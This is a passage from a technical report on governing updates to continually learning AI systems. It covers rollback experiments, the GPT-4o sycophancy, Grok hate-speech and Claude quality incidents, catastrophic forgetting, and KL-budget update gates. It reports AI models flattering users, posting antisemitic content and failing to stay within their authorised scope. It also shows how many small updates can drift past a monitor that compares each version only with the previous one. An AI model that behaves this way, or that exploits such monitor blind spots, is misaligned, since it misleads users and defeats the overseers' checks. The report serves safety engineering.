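| Measure | Static | Naive | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a policy violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

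An activation is unsafe if the new version later causes unsafe behaviour. Each round offered one new version, so the 60% probably means that the naive system installed an unsafe version in nine of the 15 final rounds. The researchers had planted faults in a similar share of versions (57%), so the 60% reflects the mix they chose, not how often real upgrades are unsafe.

The governed system avoided every unsafe activation, but it gained only 1.9 points in task success over the static system, compared with 7.4 for the naive one. These averages seem inconsistent with the paper's claim that governance preserves most of the benefit. The 5.5-point gap between the naive and governed systems could be due to chance (*p* = 0.094), and the researchers estimate that they would need 25 to 30 runs to measure it reliably.

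The process may have rejected too many good versions. In one test, the first checks accepted all 18 sound versions and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones, leaving the other six for later stages. In another test, under three sets of safety rules, the full process blocked every faulty version but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the sound ones. The paper labels the 54% to 64% figure a false accept rate, but that rate would be zero if the process blocked every faulty version.

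The sandbox caught 60% of the regressions found before activation, and the other 40% appeared only in the shadow run. The sandbox missed every case in which a module kept retrying an action, because this happened only under live timing. The researchers estimate that without shadow runs, 6.2% of activations would have been unsafe.

The researchers tested rollback by activating upgraded modules and then disturbing the simulation with sensor noise, changed object positions, delayed motors, or all three at once. Each of the five runs had 48 rollback attempts, 240 in total. The success rates for the four kinds of disturbance imply 191 successes, or 79.6%. The abstract gives 79.8%, which is probably a mistake.

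A rollback counted as a success if it restored a safe, working state. The formula includes only cases where the monitor triggered a rollback, so it leaves out disturbances the monitor missed. Unlike in RAR, a rollback could happen at any time after activation.

The paper does not break down the 49 failures. Its appendix lists general reasons why a rollback may fail, including a corrupted state, mismatched software, a late trigger and the loss of a safe way to stop. The test's design suggests that some rollbacks may also have failed because the disturbance, such as a noisy sensor, was still present after the old module returned. The paper reports that task success recovered only partly after rollbacks, which fits this explanation.

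Preparing for a rollback before activating a new version seems to help. The system checks that the old version can still be loaded and that the monitor can recognise the new version's failures. Without this check, an estimated 58.3% of rollbacks would have succeeded. The estimate comes from the full system's logs, not from rerunning the experiment.

Rollback could be harder on a physical robot than in the simulator, which can restore an earlier state instantly. A real arm may be holding an object or touching a person when its software changes. The planted faults were also kinds that the checks were designed to find, so the system could do worse against unexpected ones.

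### GPT-4o in April 2025

In the product cases that follow, operators released the faulty changes, and the systems had not learned them online. None of the companies' accounts describes an automatic monitor that triggered the reversal.

The GPT-4o case is the closest to learned policy drift, because the fault came from training on users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several changes to the model behind ChatGPT, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of good advice. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

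The update generally did well on OpenAI's stored tests, and the small share of users who tried it in a form of canary release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because users' ratings had contributed to the fault and a trial that relied on similar ratings was likely to favour the faulty model. It would have been better to test the model on a stored set of conversations in which users describe harmful plans or mistaken beliefs, and have reviewers check whether it agreed too readily.

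The release and reversal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as they intended.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- On Monday 28 April, they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

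Many users also reported that ChatGPT was excessively flattering, and AI experts and former executives raised concerns (VentureBeat, 2025). OpenAI says its staff followed user feedback and other signals that weekend, but does not say which signal was decisive.

The prompt change gave OpenAI a quick partial remedy while it prepared the slower rollback. Operators can do the same whenever changing an instruction is faster than replacing a model, but they should remove the temporary instruction afterwards. Otherwise the restored model will run with a prompt that nobody tested with it.

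OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored the previous version, including any faults it had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. In its first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company therefore also promised changes to training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. The rollback could not undo the results for any of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users who had already acted on bad advice. Restoring a model also does not clear users' saved memories, which OpenAI had seen make the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

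OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, gave more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that it had updated the code that prepares the bot's instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

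xAI's staff saw the unwanted replies on the morning of 8 July. To find the cause, they removed parts of the instructions and compared the results. They identified lines that told Grok not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to continue in the same manner.

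In its first public statement, on 9 July, xAI said that feedback from X users helped it find where the model's training could improve, CBS News reported. Two days later, it said the cause was in the code and independent of the language model, according to the statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If xAI had suspected the training and restored older weights, the faulty instructions would have remained.

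xAI stopped the service and then repaired it, so this was a lockdown followed by a fix more than a rollback to an earlier version. The company removed the old code and restructured the system. It also had to deal with the posts Grok had already published. CBS News quotes xAI as saying that it was removing them and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts. Deleting the posts protects readers, and it also matters for the bot, which reads earlier posts in a thread before it replies.

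xAI thanked users for the feedback that helped to identify the abuse. Users had also found an earlier problem. In February 2025, someone added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. xAI let the public read its prompts, and Fortune (2025) reports that several X users pointed out the line. An xAI engineer said the company reverted it immediately. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders see a change directly, instead of having to infer it from the bot's replies. After the July failure, xAI said it would publish the new prompt as well.

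### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Faults that affect only a few requests are much harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the service that runs its Claude models. None of them involved a change to the models' weights.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when the service started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the service spread its workload raised this share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected much more than others because the service tended to send a person's later messages to the same wrong server.

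The second fault was a wrong setting that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was a bug in the software that selects the next token, which could exclude the most probable one. Anthropic exposed this bug in late August when it removed a workaround for a separate problem, which it believed it had fixed. The workaround had been in place since the previous December.

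Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

An overall average can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of normal requests and 60% of misdirected ones. If 0.8% are misdirected, overall success falls by 0.24 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, an operator would need about 245,000 requests before the change and as many after it. The operator could instead compare the two kinds of server directly and detect the 30-point difference with about 30 requests on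 each.

Anthropic rolled back the incorrect setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. It also rolled back the token-selection software for one model on 4 September, and for another on 12 September after seeing more user reports. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there. This was sensible because the older software was known to work and little was lost by returning to it.

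The company promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. Even so, similar problems followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product to three further changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality and much less delay for most tasks. Users disliked the result, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
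- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then repeated at every turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

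Users again noticed the problems first, and Anthropic's internal use and evaluations did not initially reproduce them. Two unrelated experiments made the second fault hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Staff were also testing versions that differed from the one customers had. Anthropic responded by asking more staff to use the exact public version. It also planned to test every prompt change on each model and to roll out changes more gradually if they might reduce quality.

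The bug that deleted old reasoning also appears to have used up customers' allowances faster than normal. Fixing the software did not restore those allowances, so Anthropic reset the usage limits for all subscribers.

### How long the faults lasted

The next table counts the time from each release until the operator stopped or reversed the change, or corrected the fault.

| Fault | What the operator had changed | Time |
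|---|---|---|
| Grok's offensive posts | Instructions | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Training | 4 days, or 3 until the prompt change |
| Claude Code's short answers | System prompt | 4 days |
| Claude's nonsensical tokens | Server setting | 8 days |
| Claude's token selection | Sampling software | about 9 to 17 days, depending on the model |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | Conversation history | 15 days |
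| Claude's misdirected requests | Routing | 30 days |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | Default setting | 34 days |

The most obvious faults lasted the shortest time. Anyone could see that Grok's posts were unacceptable, but when a coding assistant gets slightly worse, it is hard to tell whether the assistant or a difficult task is to blame. The instruction to keep answers short was subtle but lasted only four days, probably because Anthropic was already investigating complaints. Most of the delay came before the operator knew what to reverse, so better detection would have helped more than faster rollback software.

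These cases may also understate how hard rollback would be for a system that learns continuously. Each company had a limited number of releases to search for the cause. A system updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, could go through 38 versions in eight days. If one update introduced the fault, staff could find it in about six tests by halving the range of versions each time. If the fault grew gradually, it might have no clear starting point, and the operator would have to decide how much of it to accept.

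### Withholding a version before release

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This avoided a public rollback. OpenAI had released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, whereas the doubts about Astra came from test results.

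Customers kept using their existing versions, so OpenAI had no public release to reverse and no customer records to repair, but customers also went without any improvements in the new model. A company can withhold a faulty version only if its tests detect the fault before release. OpenAI's tests in 2025 did not measure sycophancy, and Anthropic's missed faults that appeared only on certain servers or in sessions left idle for an hour.

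## Do bounded updates prevent catastrophic forgetting?

Bounded updates can reduce catastrophic forgetting if the bound applies to the system's behaviour on its older tasks, though a tight bound also limits what the system can learn. Bounding the size of the weight change protects much less, because a small weight change can greatly alter behaviour.

### How researchers score forgetting

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) gives the usual definition of forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier tasks when training introduces new ones. When new training improves performance on earlier tasks, the effect is called backward transfer.

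The most common score compares a system's best past accuracy on a task with its present accuracy. If *A*(*t*, *k*) is the accuracy on task *k* after update *t*, then forgetting after *T* updates is

*F*(*k*) = max *A*(*t*, *k*) − *A*(*T*, *k*),

where the maximum covers every test since the system learned the task. Researchers then average *F*(*k*) over the tasks.

Suppose the support assistant handles 90% of refund requests correctly just after it learns the task, 92% after the next update and 87% now. Its forgetting score is 5 points, the drop from its highest accuracy to its present accuracy. Some papers instead measure the drop from the accuracy just after learning, which is 3 points here.

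Comparing current accuracy with the best past accuracy can make noise look like forgetting. If the assistant's true accuracy stays at 90% and the operator tests it ten times, each time on 400 new requests, the best result will exceed the latest by about 2.3 points on average. Using the same requests in every test removes much of this noise.

A model that never learns anything new has a forgetting score of zero, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy on new tasks.

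### Three kinds of bound

An operator can limit the change in the weights, the change in behaviour at each update, or the total distance from a fixed reference.

| Bound | Quantity it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bound | Distance between the old and new weights | Some weights affect behaviour far more than others |
| Trust region | KL divergence between successive policies | Many small steps can still lead far from the baseline |
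| Reference bound | KL divergence between the baseline and the current policy | It can block useful change as conditions move on |

The best-known trust-region method is TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015. Ariq and Shahid describe its purpose as stable policy improvement. Chatbot developers often use the KL penalty described earlier as a reference bound. A penalty sets no maximum distance, so a large enough reward can still pull the policy far from the reference.

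As with any KL measurement, both behavioural bounds cover only the situations in which the operator compares the policies.

### Why a small weight change can alter behaviour greatly

Suppose one layer of the support assistant computes a score for referring the customer from two input numbers, which are 10 and 0 for the refund request. Adding 0.1 to the first weight raises the score by 1, which raises the probability of a referral from 25% to 48%. Adding 5 to the second weight doesn't change the score for this request, because the second input is 0. A limit of 1 on the total weight change would allow the harmful update and reject the harmless one.

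Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, gives the general rule for one layer. Any weight change *D* can be split into separate directions *v*(*j*), each with a size *σ*(*j*). If the rows of the matrix *K* are the layer's inputs on old tasks, the total squared change in its outputs is

‖*KD*‖² = Σ *σ*(*j*)² ‖*Kv*(*j*)‖².

The effect therefore depends on the size of each change and on how strongly the old inputs point in its direction. An update in a single direction can do great harm if old tasks rely on that direction, even though an update in many directions they don't use would do none.

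Wu tested three ways of updating a large language model that contains a memory table of 320 million rows. For each token, the model uses the last two or three tokens to determine which rows to look up. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, including Navajo, Armenian and Amharic.

In one version of the experiment, training could change only the table rows that the new task's examples used. All seven tasks together used 0.21% of the rows, and every other weight stayed fixed. The model's internal representations of earlier tasks still moved by 26% to 62% of their original size, and the typical probability of each correct token on those tasks fell by about a quarter. Because the values in those rows may have changed a lot, the experiment shows the weakness of limiting how many weights change, but not of limiting how far each one moves.

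The tasks interfered because they shared rows. For instance, every example used the same instruction template, so training on each new task changed rows that the earlier tasks also used.

The model rarely used the rewritten rows when processing general mathematics and programming text. After all seven tasks, it solved 68 of 128 mathematics problems, down from 71, and it still solved every programming problem it had solved before. An operator who tested only these general abilities would not have noticed that the model was forgetting the languages.

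The other two versions trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One version trained a single adapter on all seven tasks in turn, while the other trained a new adapter for each task, which Wu merged into the model. Across the three versions, forgetting correlated with the change in representations of the old tasks' inputs (rank correlation 0.85), but not with the change in representations of general text.

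A large internal change can also be harmless. With merged adapters, representations of mathematics problems moved by 64%, but correct answers rose from 71 to 94. With the shared adapter, correct answers fell to 32, but part of that drop came from a change in answer format, which raised the number of answers the scoring program could not read from 56 to 96. These results come from one random seed and one order of tasks. A second model, Llama 3 8B, showed the same general pattern with a different memory table.

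### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the main evidence that smaller behavioural changes are associated with less forgetting. It compares two ways of teaching a model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward.

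They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, in separate experiments on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six standard tests of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and had the robot open and close drawers.

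Each method's results depend on settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old ones. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while scores on the old tasks stayed nearly the same, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved the new task but caused substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from fine-tuning came with large losses of earlier ability.

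The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, so nothing explicitly limited the updates. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it learns from answers the model already tends to give.

Suppose the support assistant earns full reward whenever it answers or refers, and none when it refuses. If training eliminates refusals and raises the other two probabilities proportionally, the assistant answers with probability 0.74 and refers with probability 0.26. The new policy's divergence from the baseline, KL(*n* ‖ *b*), is then 0.05 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that never refuses. A policy trained on supervised examples to always refer would also earn full reward, but its divergence would be 1.39 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with this kind of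 reward converges to the successful policy closest to the baseline.

### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

To test what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed to train many models to completion. This would have taken too much compute with language models, so they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. The network labeled each image with a digit, and the label was correct if it was even for an even image or odd for an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. The network had already learned to classify images of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost.

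Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from it. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (*R*²) in the toy task and 71% in the language models. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

In the toy task, they also tried other predictors.

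| Predictor | *R*² |
|---|---|
| KL(*b* ‖ *n*) | 0.96 |
| KL(*n* ‖ *b*) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, adjusted for each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in any direction of the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

These figures are consistent with the argument above that weight changes are a poor guide to behaviour. The researchers also examined a claim that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights. They found that the updates only appeared sparse because of rounding. When they stored the weights more precisely, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

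KL and forgetting could be correlated only because longer or more aggressive training increases both. To test this, the researchers calculated which correct labels for the toy task would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, which they call the oracle distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model learns to give rather than on the training algorithm.

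Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage came from learning from mistakes, since it usually lowers the probability of wrong answers as well as raising that of correct ones. A version that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved much like the full method, while a method that learned from another model's correct and incorrect answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The important difference was therefore training on the model's own current answers, known as on-policy training.

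Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger KL divergence on a new task damages older abilities. They do not know whether the relation holds for the largest models or for a wider range of tasks. They also did not study reinforcement learning that reuses answers from earlier versions of the policy.

The theory also has a gap because the convergence proof concerns KL(*n* ‖ *b*), while KL(*b* ‖ *n*) was the better predictor. The larger problem for an operator is that the researchers never imposed a KL limit, so their results do not show what limit would be safe. The results do give a reason to prefer training methods that stay close to the original model.

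### Replications

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two tests of safe behaviour. The table gives the results in percentage points for the two larger models, where a negative loss is an improvement.

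| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
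| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore also credit on-policy data, but they report that the relation between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

One result from Chen and colleagues is difficult to reconcile with a simple relation between forgetting and distance from the original model. They trained models on correct answers sampled once from the original model, and these models still forgot much more than those trained by reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all distributions that give only correct answers, the one closest to the original model is the distribution of its own correct answers. The extra forgetting may occur because repeated training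 on a fixed sample pushes the model towards those particular answers, and so further from the original than the distribution requires. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

More recent work supports parts of this account. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction following in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests why supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. The examples also teach a style, and fitting that style can shift the boundary between the model's earlier answers. The analysis covers only a simple model that outputs a single token.

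*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a paper on training a model from its own feedback, assumes the relation between KL divergence and forgetting, then derives further results from it. The paper is therefore not independent evidence for the relation.

### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues challenge the idea that reinforcement learning protects old abilities by itself. They suspect that earlier studies used tests so old that the models' original training data included similar material, which could make those abilities easier to keep. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks, one after another, covering medical questions, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

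The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO is the reinforcement learning method that Shenfeld's and Chen's teams also used. GSPO is a later method without a KL penalty, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Method | Mean accuracy just after learning each task | Mean accuracy at the end | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77% | 40.30% | 22.5 |
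| GRPO | 59.34% | 48.46% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.73% | 67.32% | 2.4 |

Every reinforcement learning method caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. But a loss of 11 to 14 points is large, and the models also lost general abilities. Their average score on eleven outside tests fell from 59.50% to 53.09% with GRPO and to 50.90% with GSPO.

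The difference from the earlier studies may come from the longer sequence of tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one new task at a time and tested long-established abilities. Luo and colleagues taught five tasks in turn, so the model also had to keep skills it had just learned.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty does not prevent forgetting. For this model, the penalty reduced the fall from 10.9 points to 6.5 and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points. But they report that the benefit was inconsistent across the three model sizes they tested, and that the penalty always made new tasks harder to learn. They also say that *RL's Razor* partly credits the KL penalty for low forgetting, although its experiments did not use one.

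### Measuring KL on the old tasks

The more important criticism is that the usual penalty measures divergence on prompts from the new task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on old tasks. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on forgetting that uses KL(*b* ‖ *n*) on the old tasks' prompts, where *b* is the policy before the update. This limit has the same square-root form as the earlier limit on performance change. They argue that KL on the new task's prompts can replace KL on the old tasks' prompts only if the two sets of prompts are sufficiently alike.

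Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because nobody can list all the earlier abilities of a general model. An operator with an approved baseline, however, already has approval tests that identify behaviour that must not change, and can store the test situations as anchors and measure KL on them directly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly measures KL on the tasks that a model is supposed to retain.

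When the old data are no longer available, CPO uses a weight bound as a substitute. For a small update, the divergence on an old task is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ *F*(*i*) [Δ*θ*(*i*)]²,

where Δ*θ*(*i*) is the change in weight *i*, and *F*(*i*) measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. The sum leaves out interactions between weights. Calculating *F*(*i*) requires old data, so Luo and colleagues use a rough stand-in, which is how far each weight moved while the model was learning the old task. CPO marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them.

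The choice of which weights to protect made a large difference. Final accuracy was 55.93% without protection, 56.15% when randomly chosen weights were protected, and 67.32% when the weights that had moved most were protected. The form of the penalty mattered about as much. CPO penalises the absolute size of each change, and a squared penalty, which looks more like the formula, reached only 57.36%. The formula therefore does not fully explain why the method works, and other teams would need to repeat the result on different tasks.

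### A gate for finished updates

A gate does not change how the system learns. It examines a finished update and decides whether to accept it, shrink it or reject it. The gate proposed by Ariq and Shahid, called CABA, uses held-out anchors in the following steps:

1. Divide each batch of new data into a training part and an anchor part.
2. Train a candidate version on the training part only.
3. Form 20 mixtures of the old and candidate weights, (1 − *α*) × old + *α* × candidate, with *α* running from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05.
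4. For each mixture, compute the KL divergence from the old policy on every anchor from earlier batches, and record the largest value.
5. Install the mixture with the largest *α* whose recorded value is within the budget. If none is, keep the old weights.
6. Record the versions, the budget, the accepted *α* and the anchor closest to causing a rejection, then add the new batch's anchors to the store.

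Suppose the support assistant's refund request is the only anchor, the budget is 0.05 nats, and the candidate makes the original shift from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The full update has a divergence of 0.056, so it fails. If the update changes only the final layer, the mixture with *α* = 0.95 also fails, at 0.051, but the mixture with *α* = 0.90 passes, at 0.046. The installed assistant then refuses 1.2% of the time, less than a quarter of the original 5%, so an operator who wanted to protect refusals would need a tighter budget.

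Mixing weights is less predictable in a deep network, where a mixture of two versions can behave worse than either one. The gate therefore has to test every mixture, because a smaller step is not necessarily safer. A new prompt or tool can't be mixed with the old one in this way, so the operator would have to prepare a list of alternatives for the gate to test.

The gate also doesn't test whether an update is useful. Ariq and Shahid require a separate test of performance on the current task, using new data. They warn that the gate's repeated decisions reveal information about the anchors, even if the trainer never sees the anchors themselves, because developers learn which kinds of update pass.

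### The test on sensor data

In a small preprint study, Ariq and Shahid tested the gate on motion data from people carrying smartphones. A linear classifier had to recognise six activities. It learned from five groups of people in turn, with up to 256 anchors from each group. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Method | Final average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.04% | 1.01 points |
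| Training that also replays old examples | 93.17% | 0.85 points |
| Gate with a budget of 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 points |
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 points |

The gate eliminated the measured forgetting but kept only about 47% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy gain over the frozen model. A stricter budget of 0.02 lowered accuracy further, to 86.17%, with 0.02 points of forgetting.

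Final average accuracy already includes the effect of forgetting, because it covers all five groups after the last update. The gate prevented the fine-tuned classifier's one-point loss on earlier groups but lowered final average accuracy by more than four points. It would be worthwhile only if keeping the old behaviour mattered more than average accuracy, as it might for refusing dangerous requests.

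The classifier forgot little even without a gate, so the study was an easy test of protection against forgetting. It shows that the procedure runs and that the budget restricts learning, but it provides no evidence about language models or physical robots.

### Other ways to protect old behaviour

STABLE, a 2025 method by Hoy and Celik, gates each edit when a language model receives a series of edits through adapters. As Ariq and Shahid describe it, STABLE measures an edit's effect on a set of anchor questions by the loss of exactly correct answers, the loss of confidence in those answers, or the average KL divergence. If the effect is too large, the system scales the edit down or rejects it.

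CABA uses the worst anchor instead of an average and does not need to know the correct answers. STABLE's measure of correct answers is easier to connect with usefulness, since the assistant can change its wording without making a mistake. Ariq and Shahid did not compare the two gates. A fair comparison would need to give both gates the same candidate updates and anchors, because otherwise one gate could look better only because it received better updates.

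LCPO, a reinforcement learning method that Hamadanian and colleagues published in 2025, applies the constraint during training. It is designed for changing environments, such as a service with a fluctuating workload. According to Ariq and Shahid, the method limits how much the policy's outputs on old experiences change while it learns from new ones.

A constraint during training can be more selective than a gate. In the two-weight example, if the referral score changes too much, a gate can only shrink the whole update, including the harmless part. A trainer with access to the old refund request can leave the first weight unchanged and use the second to learn the new task. Because training then uses old situations like this one, the operator needs separate anchors to check the result.

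### What the operator gives up

A bound on behaviour reduces forgetting partly by reducing learning. In the entropy-control experiment described earlier, the model trained with a KL penalty kept more general knowledge than the one trained without it, but learned less school mathematics.

The size of this trade-off depends on the method. Replay and CPO both reduced forgetting with little or no loss on new tasks, while the gate on sensor data lost about half the benefit of learning. Before tightening a budget, an operator should therefore try to improve the update, for example by including old examples in training or having the model learn from its own current answers. The gate can then serve as a final check.

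Each of these checks covers only the kinds of input its anchors represent. If the support assistant's anchors are all refund requests, an update that makes the assistant reveal customers' addresses can pass with a divergence of zero.

The gate also preserves the baseline's errors. If the baseline refuses refunds to customers who are owed them, and one of those requests is an anchor, the gate will block any update that corrects the error. Ariq and Shahid call for a person to authorise exceptions to the gate in such cases. The operator should also record every anchor that someone removes or replaces, since an update that passes on the new set might have failed on the old one.

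## Can many approved updates add up to drift, and when may the baseline be replaced?

Small updates can add up to large drift even if each one passes its check. To catch this, a monitor has to compare the current version with a baseline that stays fixed. A baseline that never changes eventually blocks useful learning, so the operator also needs a rule for replacing it.

### How fifty small updates escape a monitor

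Suppose the support assistant's reward favours fewer referrals, and each update cuts the probability of referring the refund request to a human by 2% of its current value. The probability starts at 0.25, and the first update lowers it to 0.245. If the monitor records only whether the assistant refers or not, the KL divergence is

0.25 ln(0.25/0.245) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.755) = 0.00007 nats.

This is about 700 times smaller than a budget of 0.05 nats, so the update passes. After 50 such updates, the probability is 0.25 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.09, and the divergence from the original is 0.11 nats, more than twice the budget. A monitor that kept the original baseline would have raised an alarm at the 32nd update, when the probability was 0.13. If new versions came every five hours, as they can for Cursor's Composer, 50 updates would take about ten days.

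A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one never raises an alarm, because its reference point moves with every update. The divergence it measures falls as referrals become rarer, reaching 0.00002 nats by the fiftieth update.

Adding up the 50 readings would not help, since their sum is only 0.002 nats. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. One change 50 times as large therefore has about 2,500 times the divergence of a single small change, while the divergences of 50 small changes add up to only 50 times as much.

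The operator could lower the budget enough to catch a single step, but that would block almost every useful update. The operator may also be unable to measure such a small step. With access only to outputs, the operator would need about 117,000 samples from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.25 to 0.245.

### Bounding the total change

Ariq and Shahid extend their limit on a single update to a series of updates. If update *t* has a divergence of at most *k*(*t*) in every relevant situation, the average reward per step in a task of *H* steps changes over the whole series by at most

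Σ √(*H* *k*(*t*)/2).

The proof adds up the largest change in reward that each update could cause. Like the limit on a single update, the bound is no longer useful once it reaches 1.

This happens quickly if the operator knows only that each update stayed within a budget of 0.05 nats. In a one-step task, each update adds 0.16 to the sum, which passes 1 at the seventh update. In a ten-step task, the sum reaches 1 at the second update.

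Measured divergences give a tighter limit. In a one-step task, fifty updates of 0.00007 nats each give a limit of 0.29, while the referral probability changed by 0.16. But in a forty-step task, the summed limit still reaches 1 after about 28 updates.

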